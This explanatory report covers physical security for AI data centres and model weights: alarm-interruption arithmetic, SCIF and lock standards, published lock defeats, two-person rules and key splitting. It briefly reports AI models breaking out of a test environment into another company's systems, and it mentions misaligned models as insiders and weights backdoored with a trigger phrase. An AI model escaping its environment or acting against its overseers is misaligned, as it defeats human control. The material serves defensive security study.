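# Locking Away AI Hardware: Physical Access Control as a Safety Measure

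## What physical access to an AI system gives, and what locks are for

Physical access control is any measure that controls who can reach a machine in person, such as walls, locks, guards, badges, escorts and logs. Banks, armies and nuclear sites have long used such measures, and AI companies use them to guard the computers that train and run their models. An AI system runs on machines in particular buildings, and a person who reaches those machines can do things that ordinary users, who interact with the system through text on a screen, cannot.

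AI hardware is worth guarding mostly because of the data on it. Training an AI model means adjusting a huge number of numerical parameters until the model works well, and the final values are called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, points out that running a stolen model costs far less than building one. Building a leading model takes data, research and a great deal of computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and a thief might be able to infer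 the architecture from the weights themselves.

### The parts that a person can touch

An AI data centre is a building full of servers, many of which contain accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) built to train and run AI models. When a model is not running, its weights sit in files on storage drives. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several layers of storage, from local disks to large shared stores. It also notes that training jobs frequently save checkpoints, which are saved states of the model that each contain another copy of the weights at that moment. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink. Anyone who takes a drive with unencrypted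 weights on it has the model, and anyone who can write to the drive can swap in altered weights, such as a version trained to behave normally until a chosen phrase appears in the input.

Operators can encrypt the files, but then they must protect the keys. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy onto a scrap of paper, and it decrypts everything encrypted with it. Operators can limit this risk by releasing keys only to machines verified to be in a fit state. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described tools that make encrypted data readable only within servers verified as trustworthy, and it gives the security of model weights as one reason to adopt them. An intruder then has to extract the key from the device that stores it or subvert a server that has already received it.

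Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but today's accelerators have to compute on unencrypted numbers. While a model runs, its weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, notes that data in this memory and in the compute cores is unencrypted during computation, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in memory, warns that someone who probes the hardware may still recover weights from accelerators with "confidential computing", a hardware feature meant to isolate a running program even from the machine's administrator.

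The same memory holds users' data. Guo and Tomlinson describe caches in which accelerators keep intermediate results from the text they are processing, and they warn that a chip that does not clear its memory properly may expose remnants of this data to the next customer. But the memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so an intruder has to attack a machine while it is running, and a stolen accelerator normally contains no model.

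Weights also travel between the parts of the system. Inside a server, they usually pass from the main processor to the accelerators over a connection called PCIe. Faster links connect the accelerators within a rack, and a network connects the racks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites research in which attackers with physical access to GPUs could extract an entire neural network from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

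Servers in a data centre usually contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It lets administrators remotely restart the server, read its temperature, control how it starts up and install new firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). It can do this even when the system is powered off, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The company's security researchers examined controller firmware used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious code there can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and even the replacement of a disk. An intruder may therefore need only a few minutes alone with a server to install malicious code that remains after they leave.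 Attackers can also reach these controllers over a network, which locks don't prevent.

The crudest attacks target power and cooling. An intruder can stop the model by cutting either one, and may destroy the hardware by letting it overheat or taking a hammer to it. Training is especially fragile. Guo and Tomlinson write that the failure of a single node can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. A saboteur doesn't have to enter the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, warns of attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed.

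Physical access can let someone use a model without its safeguards. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, and put others in separate software that filters inputs and outputs. A person who runs a copied model elsewhere leaves the filters behind, and Thiergart observes that a thief can remove the safety training as well. An insider who can send requests straight to the accelerators may bypass the filters without copying anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that stolen weights pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, which anyone may download, but that a stolen model may come without any of the mitigations.

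The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, but the press reports it cites concern a Meta model and a Mistral model that leaked online, not burglaries. The evidence for physical attacks on AI systems comes mainly from laboratories and other industries. RAND also thinks it prudent to assume that the public record understates what capable attackers do, because many national security experts told it that the great majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public.

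### A place and a copy

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres have moved to 16-bit (two-byte) numbers and increasingly to 8-bit (one-byte) numbers.

IAPS calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because they are so large. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, as an engineer could with an idea for a better algorithm, and moving that much data unnoticed is hard. Size protects best against theft over a network. Sending a terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. Size is much less of an obstacle for someone in the room, because a drive that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes.

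The largest present-day AI models need more memory than a single accelerator has, so operators spread each copy over several. To serve many users, they run many identical copies at once, on thousands of accelerators and often in more than one building. IAPS describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. People often picture a locked-up AI instead as a "core", a single machine in a sealed room. If a system existed only on that machine, whoever held the key to the room would control who could touch it, and destroying the machine would end the system.

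A lock controls access to a place, but a model is information that can be copied and kept elsewhere. Someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may never find out. Even if the owner does find out, seizing the thief's drive doesn't solve the problem if other copies were made. The defender also has to protect every copy to the same standard; RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways attackers bypass a security system altogether. RAND also notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer has released it to the public. The building may still need locks to protect the equipment and the users' data.

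Some researchers want to bring back something like a core on a smaller scale. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" ranked eighth in importance. This specialised, tamper-resistant hardware would protect a copy of the weights against theft or misuse, and would move with that copy. The module is still only a proposal.

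### Who might try

RAND's list of attacks through unauthorised physical access ranges from planting a portable device and evading entry controls to armed break-in and military takeover. At the cheap end, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Four kinds of attacker matter when judging a lock.

Thieves want something to sell, and so far they have stolen hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that over $100 million of computing and related equipment has been stolen from lorries since June 2026, citing an NBC investigation. New equipment on its way to a data centre would not normally contain a model.

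An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. A lock does not keep insiders out, because their badges open it. RAND's experts disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A hostile state may want to steal a model or sabotage a rival's. For the highest of RAND's five Security Levels, Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to one with 1,000 skilled people working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

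The fourth attacker is the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported. Guo and Tomlinson class AI agents as insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues do the same for misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend). The comparison is fair with respect to trust, since human insiders and AI agents both already have access to the systems they might harm. But an AI agent doesn't go through doors, so it is clearer to use "insider" only for people.

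### Three aims

People who call for an AI to be "locked away" may want to keep people from stealing, altering or misusing it, to keep the AI from acting outside its building, or to make sure that authorised people can always stop it. Locks, guards and walls mainly serve the first aim. They contribute little to the second, because a model that does harm outside its building does so over a network connection. The third can depend on authorised people getting through a door quickly.

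Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned AI. Cutting a system off from outside networks, for example, obstructs both remote thieves and the model itself. But in her talk, Thiergart said that no system specification could contain an AI far more capable than humans indefinitely, and that strong containment could only buy time for better solutions.

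The vocabulary of computer security can obscure the third aim, which is being able to stop the model. Thiergart and colleagues state their objectives as confidentiality (keeping the model secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). Availability is close to the opposite of being able to stop the model. A guard whose job is to keep it running could easily mistake an engineer who rushes in to cut the power for a saboteur.

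A measure that serves one aim can undermine another. Suppose a company requires two authorised people to approve every command that affects a model (dual authorisation). A lone insider can no longer copy the weights by command. But if the only engineer on duty one night sees the model attacking outside computers, she cannot shut it down until a colleague approves the command. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, is that organisations should consider the risk of using it where public safety requires an immediate response. The company could exempt the stop command, but a single insider could then shut the model down at will.

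## Barriers, alarms and combination locks

Anyone with enough time and the right tools can break through a wall or open a lock. Security engineers therefore measure a barrier by its delay time, which is how long an intruder needs to get through it. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) write in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, a report from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, that the purpose of such barriers is to make an adversary's task take longer.

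The extra time a barrier adds helps only if a sensor detects the intruder, someone decides that the alarm is real, and guards arrive before the intruder has finished. Engineers call this sequence detection, delay and response.

### The race between intruder and guards

*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a calculation that a security manager could do on a programmable pocket calculator. It gives the probability of interruption, which a later version for personal computers, *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, defines as the probability that the guards arrive before the intruders have completed their task.

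In its simplest form, the analyst lists the sensors along the intruder's route and crosses out every one that trips too late, meaning that the delay still ahead of the intruder is shorter than the guards' response time. If the remaining sensors detect the intruder with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

Probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each (1 − p) is the chance that one sensor misses the intruder, so the product is the chance that all of them do. The response time runs from when the sensor trips until the guards reach the intruder. It includes the time an operator takes to check a camera and call the guards, and the time the guards take to get ready and travel.

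A hypothetical data centre has four layers of protection, each with a sensor that an intruder may trip when starting to break through that layer.

| Layer | Chance of detection | Delay at this layer | Delay left when the sensor trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 30 s | 370 s |
| Building wall | 0.8 | 60 s | 340 s |
| Data-hall door | 0.9 | 100 s | 280 s |
| Server cage | 0.9 | 180 s | 180 s |

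If the guards need five minutes to arrive, only the sensors at the fence and the building wall trip early enough, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90. The site's two best sensors, at the data-hall door and the cage, don't raise this probability because the guards would arrive 20 seconds too late after an alarm at the door and two minutes too late after one at the cage.

If the guards need 15 minutes, every alarm comes too late, so the probability is 0 however good the sensors are. But suppose the owner keeps the storage drives inside the cage in a container that takes another 15 minutes to open. Then even the cage alarm leaves the guards 1,080 seconds, more than the 900 they need. All four sensors now give enough warning, and the probability rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999.

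The example shows why designers try to put sensors far out and the strongest barriers close to the asset. Small changes can also matter a lot near a threshold. If the guards who take five minutes to respond could arrive 30 seconds sooner, the data-hall sensor would count too, and the intruder's chance of getting through uninterrupted would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Analysts judge a site by its least protected route in, because a careful intruder looks for that route. If a roof hatch in the invented building led straight to the cage, guards who take five minutes to arrive would always be too late to stop an intruder who used it, however long the front fence would have delayed them.

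The formula's result depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and it treats the sensors as independent. Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants*, regard the method as conservative because analysts usually enter cautious values, and they warn that this can lead to overbuilt defences. But assuming independence can make the estimate too optimistic, because all the alarms may go to the same operator over the same cable. The textbook appendix *EASI Model* allows for this by including the probability that the alarm reaches the response force. If the operator has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring every alarm, the 0.999 in the example falls to about 0.90, and adding a fifth sensor barely changes it.

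Guards who arrive in time may still fail to stop the attackers. Yadav and colleagues multiply the probability that guards interrupt an attack by the probability that they then defeat the attackers, so a site with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has an overall effectiveness of 0.72. Guards are also expensive. Security forces make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several US nuclear plants.

After saboteurs damage equipment at a nuclear plant, operators may still have time to prevent the reactor core from melting. When Yadav and colleagues simulated four attacks on a hypothetical plant, portable pumps and generators cut the combined probability of core damage from 0.627 to 0.255. The owner of an AI model has no comparable remedy once a thief has taken a copy of its weights out of the building.

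### Five minutes or fifteen

US rules for classified information apply the same reasoning. The intelligence directive ICD 705 governs the construction of rooms for highly classified material, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The draft SL5 standard for AI data centres adopts the directive, so these rules may come to matter for model weights. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) implements the directive through *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which distinguishes open storage, where material may be left out in the room, from closed storage, where staff must lock it in an approved container. The document takes its alarm response times from the federal regulation on Top Secret information.

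That regulation, eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage*, sets these limits:

| What the owner stores, and where | Guards must answer an alarm within | Accepted alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, approved container | 15 minutes | Inspection every two hours, or security-in-depth with an approved lock |
| Top Secret, open storage with security-in-depth | 15 minutes | None |
| Top Secret, open storage without security-in-depth | 5 minutes | None |
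| Secret, open storage with security-in-depth | 30 minutes | Inspection every four hours |

People often shorten this to "five minutes for open storage, fifteen for locked containers". As in the example, the container adds delay at the last layer, so the guards can be further away. But open storage also gets fifteen minutes if the site has security-in-depth, meaning outer layers that make it more likely that someone notices intruders before they enter the room, giving the guards more time to respond.

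The exact numbers don't follow from the formula, though, and the limits are better understood as rules of thumb that move in the right direction. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets US standards for government security equipment, rates a Class 5 container for ten minutes of forced entry and gives a Class 6 container no forced-entry rating. Neither is certain to hold off a determined intruder with power tools for 15 minutes. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as security-in-depth under ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, the construction manual for these rooms, but crossing the yard takes less than ten minutes.

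For rooms used for open storage with security-in-depth, the manual suggests walls made of three layers of plasterboard on studs, with insulation to muffle conversations. Without security-in-depth, builders add a layer of steel mesh or plywood. Only a vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete. An intruder with a saw could get through the plasterboard quickly, so the other rooms depend heavily on their alarms.

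Under ODNI's alarm requirements, testers walk through the room in bursts of four steps, at one step a second, and a motion sensor must raise the alarm in at least three of every four bursts. A door sensor must trip before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. The alarm system needs 24 hours of backup power. If the system fails, a cleared person must stay in the room or guards must watch the outside until it works again.

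Three out of four is a modest standard, since a sensor that catches only 60% of such bursts would still pass a single round of four about 48% of the time. Testers repeat the walk throughout the room and from different directions, though, which makes them more likely to identify a weak sensor. ODNI also limits false alarms to one every 30 days in each alarm zone. That matters because guards who hear false alarms every night stop trusting the alarm.

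The guards who answer an alarm may not have clearance to search the room. They secure it until a cleared person arrives to inspect it. That person has up to 60 minutes to arrive, unless the official who approved the room has set another limit.

A hall full of running servers resembles open storage because the weights stay in the racks and their memory, and an operator cannot move a working cluster into a locked container every evening. Locked cages and cabinets around the servers delay an intruder somewhat, but they need openings for power, cooling and cables.

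### How a combination lock holds out

A combination of three numbers from 0 to 99 has one million possibilities. An intruder who tried one every ten seconds without a break would need about 116 days to try them all, and would find the right one after about 58 days on average.

Few people who attack a combination lock try every combination. A traditional mechanical lock contains a stack of wheels, each with a notch, and the bolt can move only when all the notches line up. No manufacturer makes the parts perfectly, so a skilled person can learn something about the numbers from small differences in how the parts touch. Opening a lock this way is called manipulation. It is so effective because it breaks one large problem into small ones. If a lock has three numbers with 100 choices for each, an attacker who could work out each number separately would have at most 300 possibilities to try instead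 of a million.

For this reason, US government ratings measure how many hours of expert work a lock can resist. GSA's specification *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (FF-L-2740B, 2011) requires locks that protect unattended classified material to resist manipulation for 20 man-hours. In 20 hours, one attacker trying a combination every ten seconds would get through only 7,200, or 0.7% of the million. A machine would have to dial about 14 combinations a second to try them all in that time.

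GSA classes manipulation as surreptitious entry, meaning entry that neither the user nor a trained inspector could detect afterwards. The lock must also resist radiological analysis, such as X-rays, and analysis of the sounds or other signals it gives off for 20 man-hours. Testers may use automatic dialling machines and computers. The lock must resist covert entry, which leaves damage that an attacker can hide from the everyday user but not from a trained inspector, for only 30 man-minutes.

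Given these figures, inspecting a container every two hours can be an acceptable substitute for an alarm. A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts about 60 hours, three times the manipulation rating. Inspections every two hours deny an attacker that uninterrupted time, but they would do little against a burglar with a power saw, who could finish and leave between two of them.

The specification also covers ways of bypassing the dial. If someone moves the lock's cover by more than a tenth of an inch, a mechanical device must block the bolt. Testers spin the dial at 600 revolutions a minute for eight hours, then check that wear hasn't made the lock easier to open. They also expose it to electromagnetic pulses and to electrostatic discharges of 250,000 volts. The manufacturer needs a Top Secret facility clearance and must hand over the lock's source code. It may sell the lock only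 to the federal government and to buyers the government authorises, so an AI company without government work may be unable to buy one.

The basic version of the lock generates its own power, for example from turning the dial, and has no data port. GSA permits a networked version that reports who opened the door and when, but requires that no connected device be able to open the lock.

A rating covers the attacks testers knew about at the time. GSA therefore keeps testing approved locks and removes a lock from its list if someone finds a way to defeat it. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to Combination Locks* lists six models approved since 1992. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, lists an amendment to the specification from August 2018.

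The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees how the US government handles classified information, confirmed in August that agencies must phase out containers and vault doors approved under the pre-1989 labels (ISOO, 2026). Agencies have until October 2028 to remove the remaining cabinets and until October 2035 to remove the vault doors. Many of these containers and doors are worn or broken, and spare parts are often unavailable.

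### Card readers and the person behind you

Most doors in a data centre have card readers, and a SCIF may have one too. Ideally, according to ODNI, a cleared person at the entrance recognises everyone who comes in. Where that isn't possible, an automated system must check two of the following: a badge, a PIN, or a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. The system may admit no more than one in 10,000 unauthorised people and turn away no more than one in 1,000 authorised people. At a site with 2,000 entries a day, a system that only just met this standard would wrongly turn away two people daily.

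But ODNI does not allow such a system to secure the room when everyone has left. The last person out must set the alarm and lock the door with an approved combination lock. The likely reason is that a computer controls when a reader opens the door. Someone who steals a badge, alters the list of authorised people or breaks into that computer can open the door without touching the lock. An approved combination lock cannot be opened over a network, so an attacker has to come to the door and spend hours there. The main door of a SCIF also has a reader, which checks people quickly while staff are around and records who came in.

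A card reader also doesn't count the people who walk through the door. This allows tailgating, which means following an authorised person through a door before it closes, sometimes with their help. ODNI requires anyone who lets another person into a SCIF to verify that the other person has access, but many people find it awkward to challenge a colleague or someone who looks like one.

With an access vestibule, or mantrap, employees don't have to decide whether to let someone follow them in. It is a small space between two doors, and the inner door opens only once the outer door has closed. A camera, a weighing floor or a guard checks that only one person is inside, and the system may require a second form of identification. An intruder who gets through the outer door is stuck in the vestibule, which gives the guards early warning and delays the intruder somewhat.

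Like locks, vestibules do not keep insiders out, and they also slow everyone down. If each passage takes 15 seconds, a shift of 300 people needs 75 minutes to get through a single vestibule. A large site can install several, or use them only at the entrance to the data halls, where fewer people need to go.

### How combinations leak

The million possible combinations give little protection if people choose predictable ones. The physicist Richard Feynman, who opened colleagues' safes at Los Alamos as a hobby during the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoirs that about one in five of the safes he tried in one building still had a factory combination. One colleague had used the digits of a mathematical constant.

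Today's federal rules are meant to prevent this. The regulation on storage requires staff to change a combination when they put the lock into use, when someone who knows it no longer needs access (unless other controls keep that person away from the lock), and whenever someone may have disclosed it. When a safe goes out of service, staff should reset it to a standard combination, which the regulation publishes. A safe that returns to use without a new combination is therefore in the same condition as the ones Feynman found.

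Changing the combination after each departure takes more work as more people learn it. If 20 people share a combination and four leave each year, someone has to change it four times a year and tell everybody the new numbers each time, which gives people a reason to write them down. The rules on trusted staff should cover how many people may know a combination and whether any one of them may know all of it.

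Some people remember a combination by turning it into a word, using the letters on a telephone keypad. In Notice 2026-02, issued in June, ISOO (2026) reported that people were using apps on phones, tablets and computers to do this for locks on classified material. ISOO prohibited using such apps on any device that isn't accredited for information at the level the lock protects. Under the notice, a combination is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing behind the lock, so typing the combination to a Top Secret vault into a personal phone is much like typing in a Top Secret document.

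ISOO's stated concern is that the device might expose the combination. Words also make the combination easier to guess. The keys for 0 and 1 carry no letters, so a six-digit combination made from letters has only 8⁶, or 262,144, possibilities instead of a million. If the letters must spell a real word, a list of 10,000 six-letter words gives at most 10,000 combinations, which someone could try in about 28 hours at ten seconds each. The notice binds only federal agencies unless a contract or regulation extends it to the public, so a private AI developer would otherwise have to adopt the rule voluntarily.

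### Locks that researchers have beaten

In 2017, Nathan Seidle, founder of the hobby electronics company SparkFun, demonstrated a home-made robot at the hacker conference DEF CON. It opened a SentrySafe, a common consumer safe, in about half an hour, and its parts cost around $200. The dial appeared to allow a million combinations, but the lock also accepted numbers that were slightly off, which left about 33 distinct settings for each of the three numbers. One of the numbers could be identified from a small manufacturing difference. That left 33 × 33, or 1,089, combinations, and the robot dialled them until one worked. The safe had no rating comparable to the government's 20 man-hours, so the result is only weak evidence about approved locks. But it shows that a lock can be much weaker than the number of combinations on its dial implies.

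In 2019, Mike Davis, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found that he could work out what certain high-security electronic locks were doing by measuring small changes in their power consumption. Reuters reported that the locks, made by the Swiss company dormakaba, protected cash machines, pharmacy drugs and government secrets, and that Davis used an oscilloscope worth about $5,000. The method worked best on older models. Davis told the company and government officials before presenting his results.

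The company's Kaba Mas brand made two of the six locks on the DoD Lock Program's list. That doesn't prove Davis could have opened every model on the list within the rated time. But GSA's specification requires that a lock not emit signals that would let someone open it within 20 man-hours, and power consumption is such a signal. An electronic lock removes the clues that mechanical wheels give but can introduce new ones. The attacker still has to reach the lock with equipment, which an alarm on the room would make harder.

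In 2025, the researchers Mark Omo and James Rowley presented two ways to open safes fitted with Securam's ProLogic electronic locks, which several brands use on safes for guns, cash and pharmacy drugs. One method exploited a recovery feature meant for locksmiths and needed no special equipment, and the other used a small home-made device. *Wired* reported that the researchers could open a safe in seconds.

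Securam's chief executive replied that the weaknesses were well known in the industry and affected other makers' locks too. The company said it would fix them in new products but did not plan to update locks already in use, and suggested that worried owners buy a replacement. This response matters to buyers almost as much as the flaw. GSA can remove a lock from its list and make agencies stop buying it, but the owner of a commercial lock may have to learn from the news that its rating is no longer a good guide to its security.

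### When intruders got in

The break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee is a good test of the formula because much of the equipment worked. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall, but did not get inside.

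The Department of Energy's inspector general found that sensors had detected the activists, but the guards responded poorly. They were used to frequent false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the breach had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. An analyst who had multiplied the detection probabilities of the fences would have been falsely reassured, because the sensors all relied on the same guards and equipment, and those failed.

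The intruders also escaped at RAF Brize Norton, Britain's largest air force base. In June 2025, members of the protest group Palestine Action rode in on electric scooters, sprayed red paint into the engines of two military aircraft and left. Prosecutors put the damage at about £7 million. An airfield has a perimeter miles long, and the aircraft stood in the open with no further barrier around them. Once the activists were over the fence, little was left to delay them and give the guards time to respond. Sabotage also takes less time than theft, because saboteurs have finished their work before they start to leave.

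Public evidence on data centres is scarcer and older. In October 2007, masked robbers cut through a wall of a C I Host data centre in Chicago with a power saw, attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers. *The Register* reported that it was at least the fourth robbery there in about two years. The robbers bypassed the doors and any locks on them, and one night-shift employee could not stop them or get help in time. Some of the stolen servers belonged to customers, who also lost their data.

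Organisations that pay testers to break into their buildings seldom publish the results, so nobody can give a reliable success rate for data centres. The US Government Accountability Office reported a narrower measure in 2024. In 27 covert tests at federal buildings, contract guards failed to find prohibited items such as batons and pepper spray about half the time. These tests involved bag searches at the front door, where guards know that everyone must pass and have equipment to help. The results suggest caution about any calculation that assumes a human checkpoint has a 0.9 probability of detection.

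Alarms sometimes work as intended. In September 2019, two testers from the security company Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night, under a contract with the state's court administration. The alarm went off, and sheriff's deputies arrived while the testers were still there. The deputies arrested them for burglary, even though the testers had a letter of authorisation, because the county disputed the state's right to order the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

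## Two-person rules, split keys and vetted staff

Some people need access to any locked room. Once the door is hard enough to break, an attacker does better to bribe, trick or threaten one of them, and a stronger door does not prevent that. The owner can choose and supervise these people carefully, and can also limit the damage any one of them can do alone.

### Two people in the room, two people on the command

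Two-person integrity allows access to a protected asset only when two authorised people are present. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve sensitive commands. An engineer trying to steal a model might pull out a drive, which a colleague beside her would see but an approval system wouldn't detect. She might instead try to copy the weights with a command, which the approval system would stop even if the colleague didn't recognise it on her screen. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore includes both rules.

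The US armed forces developed two-person control to protect nuclear weapons. Their version requires each person to be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. Civilian sites can easily fail to meet this requirement. For example, a security guard who accompanies a technician into a data hall would notice a hammer, but probably not a malicious firmware update.

In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers had to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. The keys sat in a safe with two padlocks, and each officer knew the combination to only one. Normally a crew in another launch centre also had to turn its keys.

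These rules help only while the people around the weapon follow them. By 1960, the United States had placed nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases found American bombs on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry on guard. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for these weapons. A PAL is a lock inside the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code, which commanders keep elsewhere. Later models lock up after a few wrong attempts, and designers bury them deep in the weapon to make them hard to bypass. If the guards and the two-person rule fail, a PAL can still keep a thief from arming the weapon, but the thief will have the nuclear material.

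The security of a coded lock depends on how people handle the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

If the key is stored elsewhere, encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen drive, much as a permissive action link (PAL) keeps a thief from detonating a stolen bomb. But a model that serves customers needs its weights decrypted all day, whereas a weapon needs its code only when it is used.

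### How much a second person helps

Suppose 50 people at a company can reach its weights, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If any one of them can copy the model alone, the chance that the company has at least one such person is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

The company now requires two people for every sensitive action, but lets any two choose to work together. A theft needs at least two corrupt people among the 50, so we also subtract the chance that there is exactly one:

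1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

If the company instead assigns everyone at random to 25 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of a given pair are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that this is true of at least one pair is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵ ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25%

Requiring a second person cuts the risk to about a quarter. Preventing people from choosing their partner cuts it by a further factor of about 36.

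Real colleagues are not independent, though. A corrupt employee can try to recruit a partner. If each corrupt person in the example had a 10% chance of winning over an honest partner, the risk with fixed pairs would rise from 0.25% to about 5%. A foreign intelligence service can also find out who works together and threaten both of their families. Friendship weakens the two-person rule even when nobody is corrupt, because people who have shared a night shift for two years stop checking each other's work.

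NIST's guidance on dual authorisation also suggests that organisations consider rotating these duties to reduce collusion. Rotation gives a corrupt employee less time to win over any one partner, and a new partner may notice something the last one had come to ignore. But it also makes two corrupt employees more likely to work together eventually. If the company in the example drew new pairs at random for every shift, two corrupt employees would have a 1 in 49 chance of being paired on any given shift, and about a 64% chance of being paired at least once in 49 shifts. If one shift together is enough for a theft, rotation gradually raises the risk from 0.25% back towards 9%.

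Which effect matters more depends on the attacker. Rotation works well against someone who has to recruit a partner on the job, but poorly against two people who already work for the same foreign state. A company can get some of both benefits by announcing the pairs at short notice and drawing the two people from different departments, so they have fewer friends and managers in common.

### Splitting a secret

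A company can apply the two-person rule to combination locks by fitting two locks and giving each person the full combination to only one. Splitting a single lock's combination between two people works badly, because someone who knows two of the three numbers has only 100 possibilities left for the third. Trying them all takes about 17 minutes at ten seconds each.

Cryptographic keys allow a more flexible rule. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

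For k = 2, the method uses a straight line. Take the numbers 0 to 10 arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock, so that 11 counts as 0, 12 as 1 and so on. Let the secret be 5. The person setting up the scheme picks a random step, say 3, and starts from the secret and adds the step once for each holder:

| Position | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | The secret, which nobody receives |
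| 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Ana gets 8 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 = 11 | Ben gets 0 |
| 3 | 5 + 9 = 14 | Chloe gets 3 |

If Ben and Chloe meet, they can compare their numbers and see a rise of 3 from position 2 to position 3. They go back two steps from Ben's 0 to get −6, which is 5 on the circle. Ana and Ben, or Ana and Chloe, would get the same answer. But Ben alone knows only that his number is 0. A secret of 4 with a step of 9 would also have given him 0. Every possible secret has exactly one step that does this, so he can only guess among all 11.

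To require three people, the scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and larger groups need curves that take more points. Real keys are far larger numbers than 11. The company can still recover the key if Ana leaves or loses her share.

A split key is vulnerable when its holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on some machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and use it later without the holders.

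### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The most thoroughly documented example of these ideas is the protection of a key that helps secure the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. A security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check digital signatures on the answers, and these signatures form a chain that leads up to this single root key. Someone who stole the key and could intercept traffic might forge addresses that pass the check.

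ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA service. It publishes its practices in the *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2024). The key is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), hardened devices that use keys without releasing them. ICANN keeps these devices offline at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites to use the key.

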